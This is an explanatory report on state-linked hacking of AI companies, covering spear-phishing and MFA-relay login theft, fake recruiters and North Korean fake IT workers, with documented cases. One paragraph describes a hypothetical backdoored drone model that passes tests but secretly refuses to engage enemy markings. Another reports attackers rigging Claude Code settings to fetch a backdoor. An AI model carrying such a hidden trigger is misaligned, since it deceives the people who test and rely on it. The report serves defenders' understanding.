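# State-linked hacking of AI startups and AI infrastructure: methods, incidents and evidence

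## What is a state-linked intrusion, and what could a state want from a small AI company?

A state-linked intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers by hackers who work for a government or with its support. Governments have mounted such operations for decades, mostly against other governments, arms makers, banks and telephone networks. They now also target companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), some with only a handful of employees, and the people who maintain the shared software those companies install. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society, and the AI experts among them consistently reported that state hackers were going after American AI. Several of its authors work for companies that sell security services to AI developers, a conflict of interest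 disclosed in the paper.

A state-linked group is a set of hackers whom a government or a security company ties to a state, as employees, contractors or tolerated partners. Microsoft's guide to naming hackers counts anyone who acts for a state-aligned programme, or at its direction, as a nation-state actor, whether the purpose is spying, money or revenge. In North Korea's case, *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a study by the security companies Kudelski Security and Sekoia, describes hackers inside the country's intelligence agencies, others who operate from universities and front companies abroad, and thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs under false names. One North Korean group, Andariel, worked in 2024 with the criminals behind the Play ransomware. The judgement of who carried out an intrusion is called attribution, which comes with a degree of confidence and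 can be wrong.

Security companies also use the term advanced persistent threat, or APT. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an APT as an adversary with expertise and large resources that tries to establish footholds in a target's systems so that it can remove information or cause disruption, either immediately or later. The adversary must also be determined to keep trying for a long time and adapt to the defenders. The definition does not mention a state, although most people use "APT" for state-linked groups. It also does not require sophisticated technology, because the methods NIST lists include deception, which can be as simple as a well-written email.

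### How an intrusion unfolds

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour into fifteen goals. Five are enough to follow most cases: gaining access, keeping a foothold, spreading through the network, collecting data, and moving that data out.

A hypothetical company of ten people might train a model that recognises objects in aerial photographs, rent its computers from a cloud provider, and sell to insurers who want to count storm-damaged roofs. Its main product would be a file of model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

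One of the engineers receives a message from a supposed investor, who mentions the engineer's recent conference talk and proposes a video call. The link leads to a page offering malware disguised as an update to the meeting software. This is spear-phishing, the use of a deceptive message to make a particular person run malware or give up a login. MITRE ATT&CK lists it as a typical means of first access, along with weaknesses in servers that face the public internet. Attackers can also get in without deceiving anyone at the company, through a supply-chain compromise, in which they tamper with software, hardware or a service that the victim already trusts. For example, engineers' tools automatically fetch shared code from public package registries such as npm or PyPI, and a package the attackers have tampered with can run their code while it installs.

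The malware on the engineer's laptop is a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that lets an outsider run commands and copy files. It starts again at every login, so restarting the laptop does not end the intrusion, and it contacts a server the attackers control for instructions.

The laptop holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems, even if it holds little else of value. Attackers can use them to get into the company's cloud account, its source code and its build pipeline (engineers write "CI/CD"), the automated system that tests, packages and releases the company's software. The pipeline needs permission to change the product and often to log in to the company's servers, so attackers who take it over can do the same. A large company can divide these permissions among teams, but in a company of ten, one engineer may hold nearly all of them.

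Collecting and removing the data can be quick. If the model has seven billion weights of two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes, and a connection that sends 100 megabits per second would upload it in about 19 minutes. The company's own source code would probably take seconds, and a cloud key is a single line of text.

Not every attack gets this far, and public accounts are often unclear about how far one got. If the engineer ignores the supposed investor, the attack is only an attempt. Once the malware runs, there has been an intrusion, but establishing a theft takes further evidence, such as records of large outgoing transfers. Some intruders have aims other than theft. They may alter or destroy data, or use the build pipeline to insert their own code into the next release, which makes the attack a supply-chain compromise of the company's customers.

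### What the company holds, and who might want it

A ten-person company can hold many kinds of things worth stealing. Most of the pairings below are inferences from what states and criminals have sought elsewhere, not records of thefts from AI start-ups.

| Asset | What a thief gains | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model, without the cost of training or the owner's controls | States and developers trying to catch up; armed forces |
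| Training code and data | The method, which also helps with the next model | The same, and commercial rivals |
| Customers' prompts | Whatever customers typed or uploaded, including confidential documents | Intelligence services; extortionists |
| Cloud and API keys (credentials for rented computers and for other companies' software) | Computing power at the victim's expense, and a way into further systems | Almost any attacker |
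| Defence contracts | What a military is buying, and from whom | Rival militaries and intelligence services |
| Cryptocurrency | Money that is easy to move across borders | North Korea; criminals |
| Access to larger customers | A trusted route into a better-defended organisation | Spies and criminals alike |

Model weights attract the most attention in public debate, with some reason. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), estimates that a leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and expects such models to be attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states. A thief could also remove the safeguards. Yet the report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The argument also applies less to a small company than to a leading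 laboratory, because many start-ups adapt a model whose weights are free to download. A state can download those weights too, but not the specialised data, training recipe and test results behind the adaptation. Gekker and colleagues suggest that such "algorithmic insights" may have strategic value beyond the weights.

A recent case shows how a break-in at an AI company can expose its keys and its connections to other companies. Criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. Fireworks is an inference provider, which means it runs AI models on its own or rented machines to answer customers' requests, and it has more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first intruders took billing information and secrets, meaning credentials of the kind described above. Later that month, attackers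 came in through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks's development machines, ran their own workload there and obtained datasets. Notion, a much better-known company that used Fireworks, then had to announce that some of its own customers were affected. Nobody has tied these break-ins to a state, but a spy would find the same secrets, datasets and customer connections in the same places.

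North Korea's plainest motive is money. According to Clifford and colleagues, the country has used hacking to raise revenue since about 2014, reportedly bringing in between hundreds of millions and over a billion dollars a year, which helps pay for its weapons programmes. Their largest example is the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Microsoft (2024) lists cryptocurrency theft alongside more traditional espionage, such as stealing information on weapons systems and sanctions policy. An AI start-up that owns no cryptocurrency can still be worth targeting, because its employees may own some. In June 2026, North Korean hackers poisoned the packages of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Their malware checked victims' browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions (Microsoft, 2026).

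An attack on an AI company is not necessarily aimed at its AI. A group can also seek both money and intelligence. Clifford and colleagues describe North Korean groups that first got into a network for money and then used the access to gather intelligence, and espionage units that steal money to cover their own costs.

### One model, two kinds of buyer

Suppose the aerial-photograph company gains a defence ministry as a customer. The ministry wants to find vehicles in drone pictures, and with some extra training the company can adapt its model for counting damaged roofs to do this. The product is now dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Chips, code and hosting can also be dual-use. A technology can be dual-use before any army has bought it, because someone could adapt the civilian version for military use.

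When a company sells a military version of its model to a ministry, different attackers might take an interest in it, but its security may stay the same. The ministry may run its copy on a closed network, but if the engineers train the military and civilian versions on the same rented machines, an intruder can reach the military one through the civilian business. A rival army could use stolen weights to test which kinds of camouflage the model fails to detect.

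A state might also prefer to tamper with the model and leave it in place. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden sabotage in AI systems, describes a hypothetical drone that performs normally in every test but has secretly learned to recognise an enemy's markings and not to engage. According to the study, states are the most likely culprits for this sort of attack, though the diplomatic consequences of being caught deter them. The scenario shows why a state might be interested in a supplier even if it doesn't need that supplier's weights.

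### Why one group has several names

Security companies often track the same hackers under different names. Microsoft calls the group behind the Mastra attack Sapphire Sleet ("Sleet" is its label for North Korean groups). It says the group mainly targets cryptocurrency, venture capital and blockchain organisations, and "overlaps" with what other companies track as UNC1069, BlueNoroff, Stardust Chollima and several more. The security company CrowdStrike, which uses the name Stardust Chollima, lists sixteen other names in its profile of the group. It considers the group likely to be part of Bureau 121, a unit of North Korean military intelligence.

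Sapphire Sleet and Stardust Chollima overlap, but the two names may not cover exactly the same activity. Microsoft has traced Sapphire Sleet back to at least March 2020, and CrowdStrike has traced Stardust Chollima back to at least 2015. Both dates could fit a single group, since each is only the latest it could have started, but the gap may also mean that the two companies define the group differently.

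The main reason for the confusion is that each security company sees different evidence. It collects traces from its own customers' computers, groups intrusions that seem related, and names the group. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) point out in *Hesperus is Phosphorus* that these traces are short-lived and private, so a company that was not watching the affected machines at the time cannot check another's conclusion. Commercial interest, customers' privacy and national security law all discourage companies from sharing them.

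Provisional labels add more names. Google gives clusters of activity the prefix "UNC", for "uncategorised", while they are in the early stages of investigation. In July 2026 Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gave UNC1069 a permanent name, Midnight Neptune, but earlier publications still use the old label. Hackers also share tools and reorganise. Analysts once named a single group "Winnti" after its malware, but later found that several groups had the same malware. Clifford and colleagues think APT38, another name on CrowdStrike's list, has probably split in two. In *Tempted to Classifying APT Actors* (2025), Japan's national incident-response team, JPCERT/CC, groups APT38, BlueNoroff, Stardust Chollima and Sapphire Sleet together, but warns that the meanings of "APT38" and "BlueNoroff" have shifted over the years to include successors and offshoots.

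Most groups have few known names. Roa and colleagues gathered 3,287 names from public sources and linked those that some source had listed as equivalent. This produced 977 clusters, of which 62 per cent contained a single name and only 2 per cent had fifteen or more. The number of names correlated strongly with the number of published reports on a group (0.92), so a long list of aliases is mostly a sign that many companies have tracked the group.

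The same study shows how fragile the lists are. In its largest cluster, only one listed equivalence joined a set of North Korean names to a set associated with China's army. Removing that link eliminated almost 35 per cent of the implied pairs of aliases.

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a joint table for translating between the names they give hacking groups. Microsoft explicitly described it as a reference guide, not a single naming standard. It therefore makes sense to keep the name used by the company that made a particular finding. Seeing "Sapphire Sleet" in one report and "UNC1069" in another is good reason to suspect the same people, but not quite proof.

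### Intrusion, distillation and insider theft

A state or a foreign company can also get at an AI developer's work without breaking in. One way is distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This takes a great many questions and answers, which the copier can collect through customer accounts. The accounts may be fraudulent, and the practice may break the developer's terms. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of campaigns of this kind in September 2026. The copier gets an imitation of the model's behaviour, but not its weights, any credentials, other customers' prompts or a foothold in the developer's network. A developer can respond to distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts, but those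 measures would do nothing about malware on an engineer's laptop.

Insider theft differs from hacking because a trusted employee already has a login and a reason to open the files, so there may be no break-in to detect. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer who was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Such a theft can help a state as much as a hack can, but the safeguards mostly concern people, and include background checks, narrow permissions, and monitoring who copies what.

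The rest of this report covers intrusion, and discusses distillation and insider theft only where they might be mistaken for it. A North Korean worker who wins a remote job under a false identity is a borderline case. The worker has a genuine login, like an insider, but got it by deceiving the employer, which is closer to spear-phishing than to an employee's betrayal. This report counts such cases as intrusions when the worker uses the access to steal data or money, or to let other hackers in.

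## How do state-linked groups phish people who work on AI?

The engineer at the roof-counting company ran a program that looked like an update to meeting software. In this form of spear-phishing, attackers take control of a computer by getting someone to run malware, often in an attachment. The other main form uses a fake login page to take control of an account. Login theft may leave nothing on the target's computer for antivirus software to find, and it works well against targets that keep email and documents with a cloud provider, as many small companies do.

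Hackers have tried both malware lures and login theft on people who work on AI. The clearest public examples date from May 2024 for malware lures and July 2026 for login theft.

### A malware lure: the SweetSpecter emails

In May 2024 someone who claimed to be a ChatGPT user with a problem emailed a small number of employees at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The message came from a free email account and had a zip archive attached, named "some problems". Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, an analysis by a company that screens email for other organisations, called the group behind the emails UNK_SweetSpecter. ("UNK" marks a provisional name, like Google's "UNC".)

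The pretext made sense because people who ask for technical help often attach screenshots or error logs, and a zip archive is a normal way to send several files at once.

The archive contained a Windows shortcut, a small file that usually opens something else but can also carry instructions. Opening it started a script that displayed a Word document listing what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT, which was roughly what the email had promised. In the background, the script installed a component that let it use Windows functions directly, then decrypted and started the SugarGh0st RAT.

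SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an older remote access trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers have typically used. It could take screenshots, run commands, copy files out and record keystrokes, which would sooner or later have included a password. It also restarted after a reboot, using the name of a genuine Windows program with a zero in place of the letter O.

The hackers made little effort to disguise their methods. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, had described SugarGh0st in November 2023, when hackers were using it in Central and East Asia. Six months later, the shortcut file was nearly identical to the ones Talos had published and had the same falsified timestamps. Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the steps in the attack technically sophisticated.

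The choice of recipients was much more careful. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten, all apparently directly connected to one American AI organisation. It had seen only a handful of other SugarGh0st campaigns, whose targets included a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Almost all the email addresses in these campaigns seemed to be publicly available, so the hackers probably did not need to break into anything to find them. The sender also wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel", so the hackers may have targeted the first recipients partly to reach their colleagues.

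Proofpoint did not name the organisation but described it as a leading AI organisation based in the United States. Press coverage at the time, such as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), repeated that description. Five months later, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reported that the group had targeted OpenAI employees. The attachment has the same name in both companies' accounts, and Proofpoint supplied OpenAI's picture of the email, so they are almost certainly describing the same campaign.

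OpenAI says its security team received a tip in May 2024 and contacted the employees thought to be targets. The company's filters had stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work inbox, and OpenAI describes the attempts as failures. However, the hackers had also written to some employees' personal addresses, which company mail filters do not normally cover. OpenAI does not explain what happened to those messages. The public record contains evidence of an attempt on OpenAI, but none that the malware ran on anyone's computer or that the group stole anything.

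Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, though it could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. It noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American efforts to limit China's access to the technology. Proofpoint's list of evidence shows that the malicious archive was first seen that same day. The attack was therefore already prepared, and the news report is very unlikely to have prompted it, although the policy might have.

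The hackers also used ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that shared infrastructure with the campaign. The account holders had asked which themes would interest government employees, what to name an attachment so that filters would not block it, and how to reword a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged that the answers gave them nothing they could not have found in public sources. That judgement applies only to the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

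### Login theft: the TA419 campaign

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a more recent group, TA419, which Proofpoint considers aligned with China. According to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026), this was the first public report on the group. Since at least April 2025, TA419 had been trying to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

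By early 2026 the group was using AI as a lure. In February it posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". Whether and how the US military should use Claude was in public dispute, so an analyst might well have expected the company to seek outside views. Posing as someone requires only a name and some knowledge of their job, so the email is not evidence that anyone had broken into Anthropic.

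The larger campaign began on 8 July 2026. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The hackers posed first as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy specialist. They invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a supposed Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

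These first emails contained no malicious links or attachments, so a filter that looks for them would have found nothing, and a suspicious recipient could have inspected only the invitation itself. Only people who replied received a shortened link, which supposedly led to further information. By then they were expecting a document from someone they had already written to.

The link led first to a website the hackers controlled. It showed a loading screen styled like OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, while it checked that the visitor was human. Such checks are common on legitimate sites. This one probably also kept out the automated scanners that security companies use to look for phishing pages.

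The visitor then arrived at a second site, which displayed what looked like a OneDrive folder of relevant documents. Clicking on one opened a Microsoft login window. This window was a fake, drawn inside the web page with a modified version of a free tool called Frameless BitB ("browser in the browser"), according to Woollacott (2026) in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Checking the address bar in such a window before typing a password doesn't help, because the attackers draw the address bar too. One sign of a fake is that the window can't be dragged beyond the edge of the real browser.

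A simpler phishing page would have recorded the password and stopped there. Many organisations protect themselves against this with multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a short-lived code from a phone. TA419's page defeated such codes by passing everything on to Microsoft as the victim typed it, a technique known as "adversary in the middle". It worked roughly as follows:

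1. The victim enters a password in the counterfeit window, and the page forwards it to Microsoft's real login service.
2. Microsoft asks for a code, and the victim types it into the same window.
3. The page forwards the code while it is still valid, and Microsoft accepts the login.
4. Microsoft issues session cookies, small pieces of data with which a browser proves on later visits that its user has already logged in.
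5. The page captures the cookies, which the hackers can then use in a browser of their own.

The stolen cookies matter more than the password because whoever holds them can open the account without entering a password or code again until the session ends. TA419 had added its own script to the kit. The script showed the hackers how far each victim had got, submitted codes immediately and accepted Microsoft's offer to "Keep me signed in" to make the session last longer. The relay would also have got past many of organisations' rules on who may log in and under what conditions. Proofpoint recommended passkeys, a form of login that resists this kind of phishing.

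A stolen Microsoft 365 account can hold years of email, shared documents and contacts. The hackers could also use it to email the victim's colleagues from a genuine address. The colleagues would have less reason to suspect those emails than a message from a stranger claiming to be Lynne Parker.

### How many people TA419 wrote to, and what it gained

Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The hackers may have written to others whom Proofpoint could not observe. Proofpoint did not name the targets, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. The false Parker invited him to join a new AI policy project. Engler told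 Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" and that he discovered the deception by checking with other people in the field. The real Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who had received such messages.

The Reuters story does not report a confirmed account takeover, and the one target it named did not fall for the deception. Press descriptions of the kit can give a different impression because they explain what happens when a victim completes the login. Mascellino, for instance, writes that TA419 "walks away with the session cookies", but this describes a successful attack and does not establish that anyone at these organisations completed the login.

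The July campaign targeted AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms who worked on subjects such as regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The body of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, describes the same targets as the other accounts, but its headline refers to "AI firms" and its opening sentence to "artificial intelligence companies". Proofpoint thought that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The campaign is good evidence that hackers are interested in people who know about AI policy, but it is not a documented attack on an AI company. The same technique would work equally well on an engineer.

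Emails that misuse an AI company's name can also come from senders with no link to a state. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign from 20 to 22 April 2026 in which the senders pretended to be Anthropic and warned recipients that their Claude accounts had broken the rules. Like TA419, they were after passwords and access tokens, but they wrote to people at more than 2,000 organisations. Microsoft's description does not tie the campaign to a government. Ordinary companies face mass phishing of this kind much more often than personal messages from someone posing as a White House official, and an employee who receives a phishing email cannot easily tell who is behind it.

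### Patience and ordinary tools

Two campaigns from 2025 show that TA419 did not invent the tactic of waiting for a reply, and that hackers can take over a computer with little malware. Neither campaign focused specifically on AI.

In July and August 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 emailed people in the US government, think tanks and universities, most of whom worked on trade, economic policy or US-China relations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group posed as the chair of the House committee on competition with China and as the US-China Business Council. The chair was John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025), which appears to concern the same activity, reports that his committee confirmed the impersonation and that emails also went to business groups, Washington law firms and at least one foreign government.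 SecurityWeek describes TA415 as a private contractor to the Chinese government that operates from Chengdu as Chengdu 404 Network Technology.

TA415's method is relevant to AI companies because it relied on a tool that many of their engineers use every day. Visual Studio Code is a popular program for writing software, and its Remote Tunnel feature lets a developer work on one computer from another. SecurityBrief explains that TA415's emails started a chain of steps that tried to set up such a tunnel between the victim's machine and the hackers. The hackers could then have kept access without installing a conventional trojan like SugarGh0st. The group also passed instructions through Google Sheets and Google Calendar, which Proofpoint thought was meant to blend in with normal traffic to trusted services. At a software start-up, a tunnel like this could look like an engineer working from home,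 so it might attract less attention than it would on an accountant's laptop at a bank.

UTA0388, a group that the security company Volexity described in October 2025 and also considered aligned with China, built rapport more explicitly. From June of that year, it wrote to people in North America, Asia and Europe, posing as researchers from made-up organisations. Its early emails linked to a malicious archive. Later, the hackers held a conversation first and sent the link once the target had engaged, which Volexity called "rapport-building phishing". Volexity also concluded that the group was using a language model to help write its emails, which were in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. One clue was that some emails mixed languages for no apparent reason.

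Writing fluent text in five languages used to require people who knew them, and holding a conversation with each target took a good deal of someone's time. If a model can do most of both, hackers have less need to choose between approaching ten people carefully and thousands crudely. But the known campaigns against AI experts were small, and Volexity found evidence that phishing messages take less work to write, not that they succeed more often.

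### Why a small AI company is easy to write to

In all of these campaigns, the hackers spent more effort on the story than on the technology. SweetSpecter used an old trojan and a free email account, TA419 adapted a free phishing kit, and TA415 used the kind of software its victims use. They needed a request that the recipient would find normal, such as a problem report sent to support staff or a committee invitation sent to a policy expert. The hackers could learn enough from public sources to write such requests.

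None of these groups is publicly known to have used these lures on an early-stage AI company, but the same approach would probably be easier there, starting with the support inbox. The roof-counting company publishes a support address for customers. An insurer complaining that the model had miscounted damaged roofs would naturally attach the photographs, perhaps in a zip archive, and the company would need to open them to investigate. An attacker could pose as such a customer by changing very little of the email SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI.

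What attackers can reach also depends on who opens the archive. A large company can have support staff read messages from strangers on computers with no access to the product. In a company of ten, the engineer who trained the model may open the message on the laptop that holds the cloud keys. SweetSpecter had to ask OpenAI's employees for an introduction to technical personnel, a step attackers may not need at a very small company.

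Founders are exposed in a different way, because they give talks, appear on podcasts and announce their funding, partly to attract customers and investors. A hacker can learn from this what the founder is working on, who has invested, and which conference or meeting would make a plausible opening line. The hacker can then pose as an investor and write to the founder, or pose as the founder and write to an employee or customer. TA419's February email worked on the second principle, since it relied on an analyst wanting to help someone at Anthropic. Fake recruiters use a related approach, offering a job instead of asking for help.

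Employees at a small company can check a strange request from the founder more easily than those at a large one, because they can often just ask and everyone knows everyone's voice. Messages from outside are harder to check. Engler had colleagues across his field who could tell him that something was wrong with the invitation from Parker, but a founder who hears from an unfamiliar investor may have nobody to ask, and may not want to seem difficult when the company needs the money.

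## How do fake recruiters and fake employees get inside?

Some North Korean operatives pose as recruiters or investors and trick developers into installing malware. Developers looking for a job are vulnerable because they expect to open files and run code for people they have never met. Other operatives apply for remote jobs under false names. If hired, they receive a salary, a laptop and genuine logins from a company whose staff may have seen them only on a video call.

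### The fake recruiter

Researchers first documented the best-known fake-recruiter campaign, Contagious Interview, in November 2023. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future, which describes the campaign in detail in *PurpleBravo’s Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain*, calls the hackers PurpleBravo and considers them state-sponsored. They approach software developers, especially those who work with cryptocurrency. Sophos, which calls the group NICKEL ALLEY, reports in *NICKEL ALLEY strategy* that the hackers often set up a LinkedIn page for an invented company and a matching account on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A cautious developer who looks up the company will therefore find these pages.

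Around March 2025, someone posing as a recruiter for Lumanagi, supposedly a cryptocurrency exchange, contacted a developer in South Asia. The recruiter sent a Google document that described the project, the vacancy and the next steps for a practical interview. The document also included a design for the exchange, in Hungarian.

The practical interview is often a coding test. The candidate downloads a repository, a folder of all the project's code, and runs it to fix or extend it. One of its many files contains disguised malware. In repositories that Recorded Future examined, this was BeaverTail, which copies saved logins and can fetch further malware, including remote access trojans. Because the candidate runs the malware, the hackers don't need a flaw in anyone's software. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) notes that a single interaction lets them get in, run their code and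 collect credentials.

Most of the group's tools look for browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. One trojan, InvisibleFerret, also searches for documents, configuration files and source code, but skips any file larger than 100 megabytes. On a laptop at the roof-counting company, it would skip the 14-gigabyte file of model weights but take the source code and any cloud keys that an engineer had left in a configuration file. The hackers could then use those keys to fetch the weights, though the tool's settings suggest that they designed it to steal smaller files.

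When a job applicant takes a fake recruiter's test on a work computer, the attack also reaches their current employer. Recorded Future thinks this probably happened in several cases. It linked 3,136 internet addresses, mostly in South Asia and North America, to likely targets between August 2024 and September 2025. It also identified twenty "potential victim organizations" in AI, cryptocurrency, financial services, IT services, marketing and software development. Some AI companies may well have had an infected machine on their network, but being listed as a potential victim does not confirm an intrusion, let alone a theft.

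Validin's *Inside DPRK’s Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) describes a variant aimed more directly at AI workers. The hackers built a job-application site for people applying to major American AI and cryptocurrency firms. The site imitated the recruiting service Lever, according to SC Media's *Fake job site aids North Korean hackers*. Lyngaas, in *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms*, reports that the operatives wanted long-term access to applicants' computers before the applicants joined a company. For this to lead to an intrusion at an AI company, an applicant would have to run the malware, get a job there and use the same computer or passwords for work. The site is good evidence that the hackers wanted to reach AI companies this way, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

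### Fake meetings

Some fake recruiters send a link to a video call instead of a coding test. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers intrusions of this kind at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. According to CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026), the hackers created false recruiter profiles, invited targets to fake meeting platforms and persuaded them to run supposed fixes for a technical problem, a trick known as ClickFix. The profile photographs contained SynthID watermarks, invisible marks that show an image came from an AI model, though these don't show that AI ran the campaign.

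Once inside, the hackers changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the companies' internal repositories so that starting the tool downloaded a backdoor. One deceived employee could therefore expose colleagues who had never heard from a recruiter. Google tentatively linked the activity to a suspected cluster of Midnight Neptune, the North Korean group it used to call UNC1069. The public account does not name the victims or give a figure for losses. The targets were cryptocurrency organisations, not AI companies, but many AI companies use the same programming tools.

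Google found that UNC1069 had used a hijacked Telegram account, a fake Zoom meeting and the same ClickFix trick in an earlier intrusion at a financial technology company. The victim also reported seeing AI-generated video.

Real attackers have also posed as investors, like the one in the roof-counting example. Moonlock's *Fake VCs target crypto talent in a new ClickFix campaign* describes people who posed as venture capitalists on LinkedIn and sent their targets to fake meeting pages. Moonlock noted similarities with UNC1069 but left the attribution open. Hackers can also reach software that thousands of companies install by deceiving its maintainer, as they did with Axios, a popular npm package unrelated to the news outlet.

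Fake job offers have been linked to Iran as well as North Korea. SecurityWeek reports that UNC1549, a group Google ties to Iran, has used fake recruitment sites to spread malware while posing as aerospace, technology and thermal imaging companies, including drone makers. An engineer who builds vision models for drones could plausibly receive a fake offer from either country.

### The fake employee

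Operatives who want to be hired as employees start by applying for many jobs. ITPro's *The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss* reports that one group of North Korean workers, which Recorded Future calls PurpleDelta, sent as many as 60 applications a day under at least 22 invented identities. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, from the login-software company Okta, links more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. The Record adds that only about half of the targeted organisations were in information and technology and that 27 per cent were outside the United States. Okta's figures count interviews rather than hires, and the company would not explain how it compiled them, for fear of tipping off the workers.

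The workers have become good at passing as legitimate candidates. PurpleDelta's members used AI-generated photographs and bought identity documents from an illicit service. In interviews, they pasted transcribed questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, sometimes repeating its mistakes.

A successful applicant who falsely claims to live in New Jersey needs the company laptop to be there. An accomplice in the state receives it and keeps it running, often alongside many others, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The accomplice may attach a device that lets someone abroad see the screen and control the keyboard and mouse. The worker then appears to the employer to be logging in from the expected place and machine with the correct password. Between 10 and 17 June 2025, the FBI searched 21 suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops.

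Fake employees first collect a salary, and for some that may be the whole purpose. According to the US Department of Justice's June 2025 press release, *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions*, individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year, and together they bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

Others steal from their employers, sometimes after a long wait. An indictment in Georgia alleges that two North Koreans, who worked together from the United Arab Emirates, used false identities to get jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and a virtual token company in Serbia. The man at the Serbian company recommended another North Korean applicant, whom the company also hired. Both employers eventually gave the men projects with access to cryptocurrency. The man at the Serbian company allegedly took $175,000 about nine months after he was hired. The man at the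 Atlanta company allegedly waited about fifteen months, then changed the code of two smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) and took $740,000. All four defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

North Korean workers have also copied confidential data and demanded money from the employer. Dismissing the worker doesn't recover the files, so the extortion can continue afterward.

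### The Californian defence contractor

The same June 2025 announcement contains the strongest public case at a company that builds AI. It concerns an unnamed defence contractor in California that develops "artificial intelligence-powered equipment and technologies". From about 19 January to 2 April 2024, an "overseas co-conspirator" accessed the company's laptop and files without authorisation and stole technical data. Some of the data was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology.

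The contractor was one of more than 100 American companies affected by a single scheme, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The conspirators used the identities of more than 80 Americans and set up shell companies so that the workers seemed to belong to legitimate businesses. In a five-count indictment, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged one American, Zhenxing Wang, and six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals. They charged a second American, Kejia Wang, separately.

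Both Americans later pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit identity theft. Neither pleaded guilty to stealing the contractor's data. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, reports sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang, with the other eight defendants still at large. The scheme's links to North Korea include meetings in China in 2023, where Kejia Wang discussed it with overseas contacts, among them a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

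This intrusion is better documented than most on the public record, with approximate dates, guilty pleas and a short description of what was taken. The export-controlled data came from a maker of AI-powered equipment and could include a model or its training code, but it could equally be hardware drawings. The department does not identify the person who took it or say whether North Korea's weapons engineers ever received it. The scheme raised more than $5 million from about a hundred employers, and the number of employers suggests the workers were looking for jobs in general rather than this contractor's technology.

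Other victims of the scheme also handled sensitive goods. The Stack reports that one was a semiconductor distributor, and that a serving American soldier with "secret" clearance hosted laptops at home in California. A senior FBI official warned that more government contractors might be at risk, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025).

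### The technology sector as a whole

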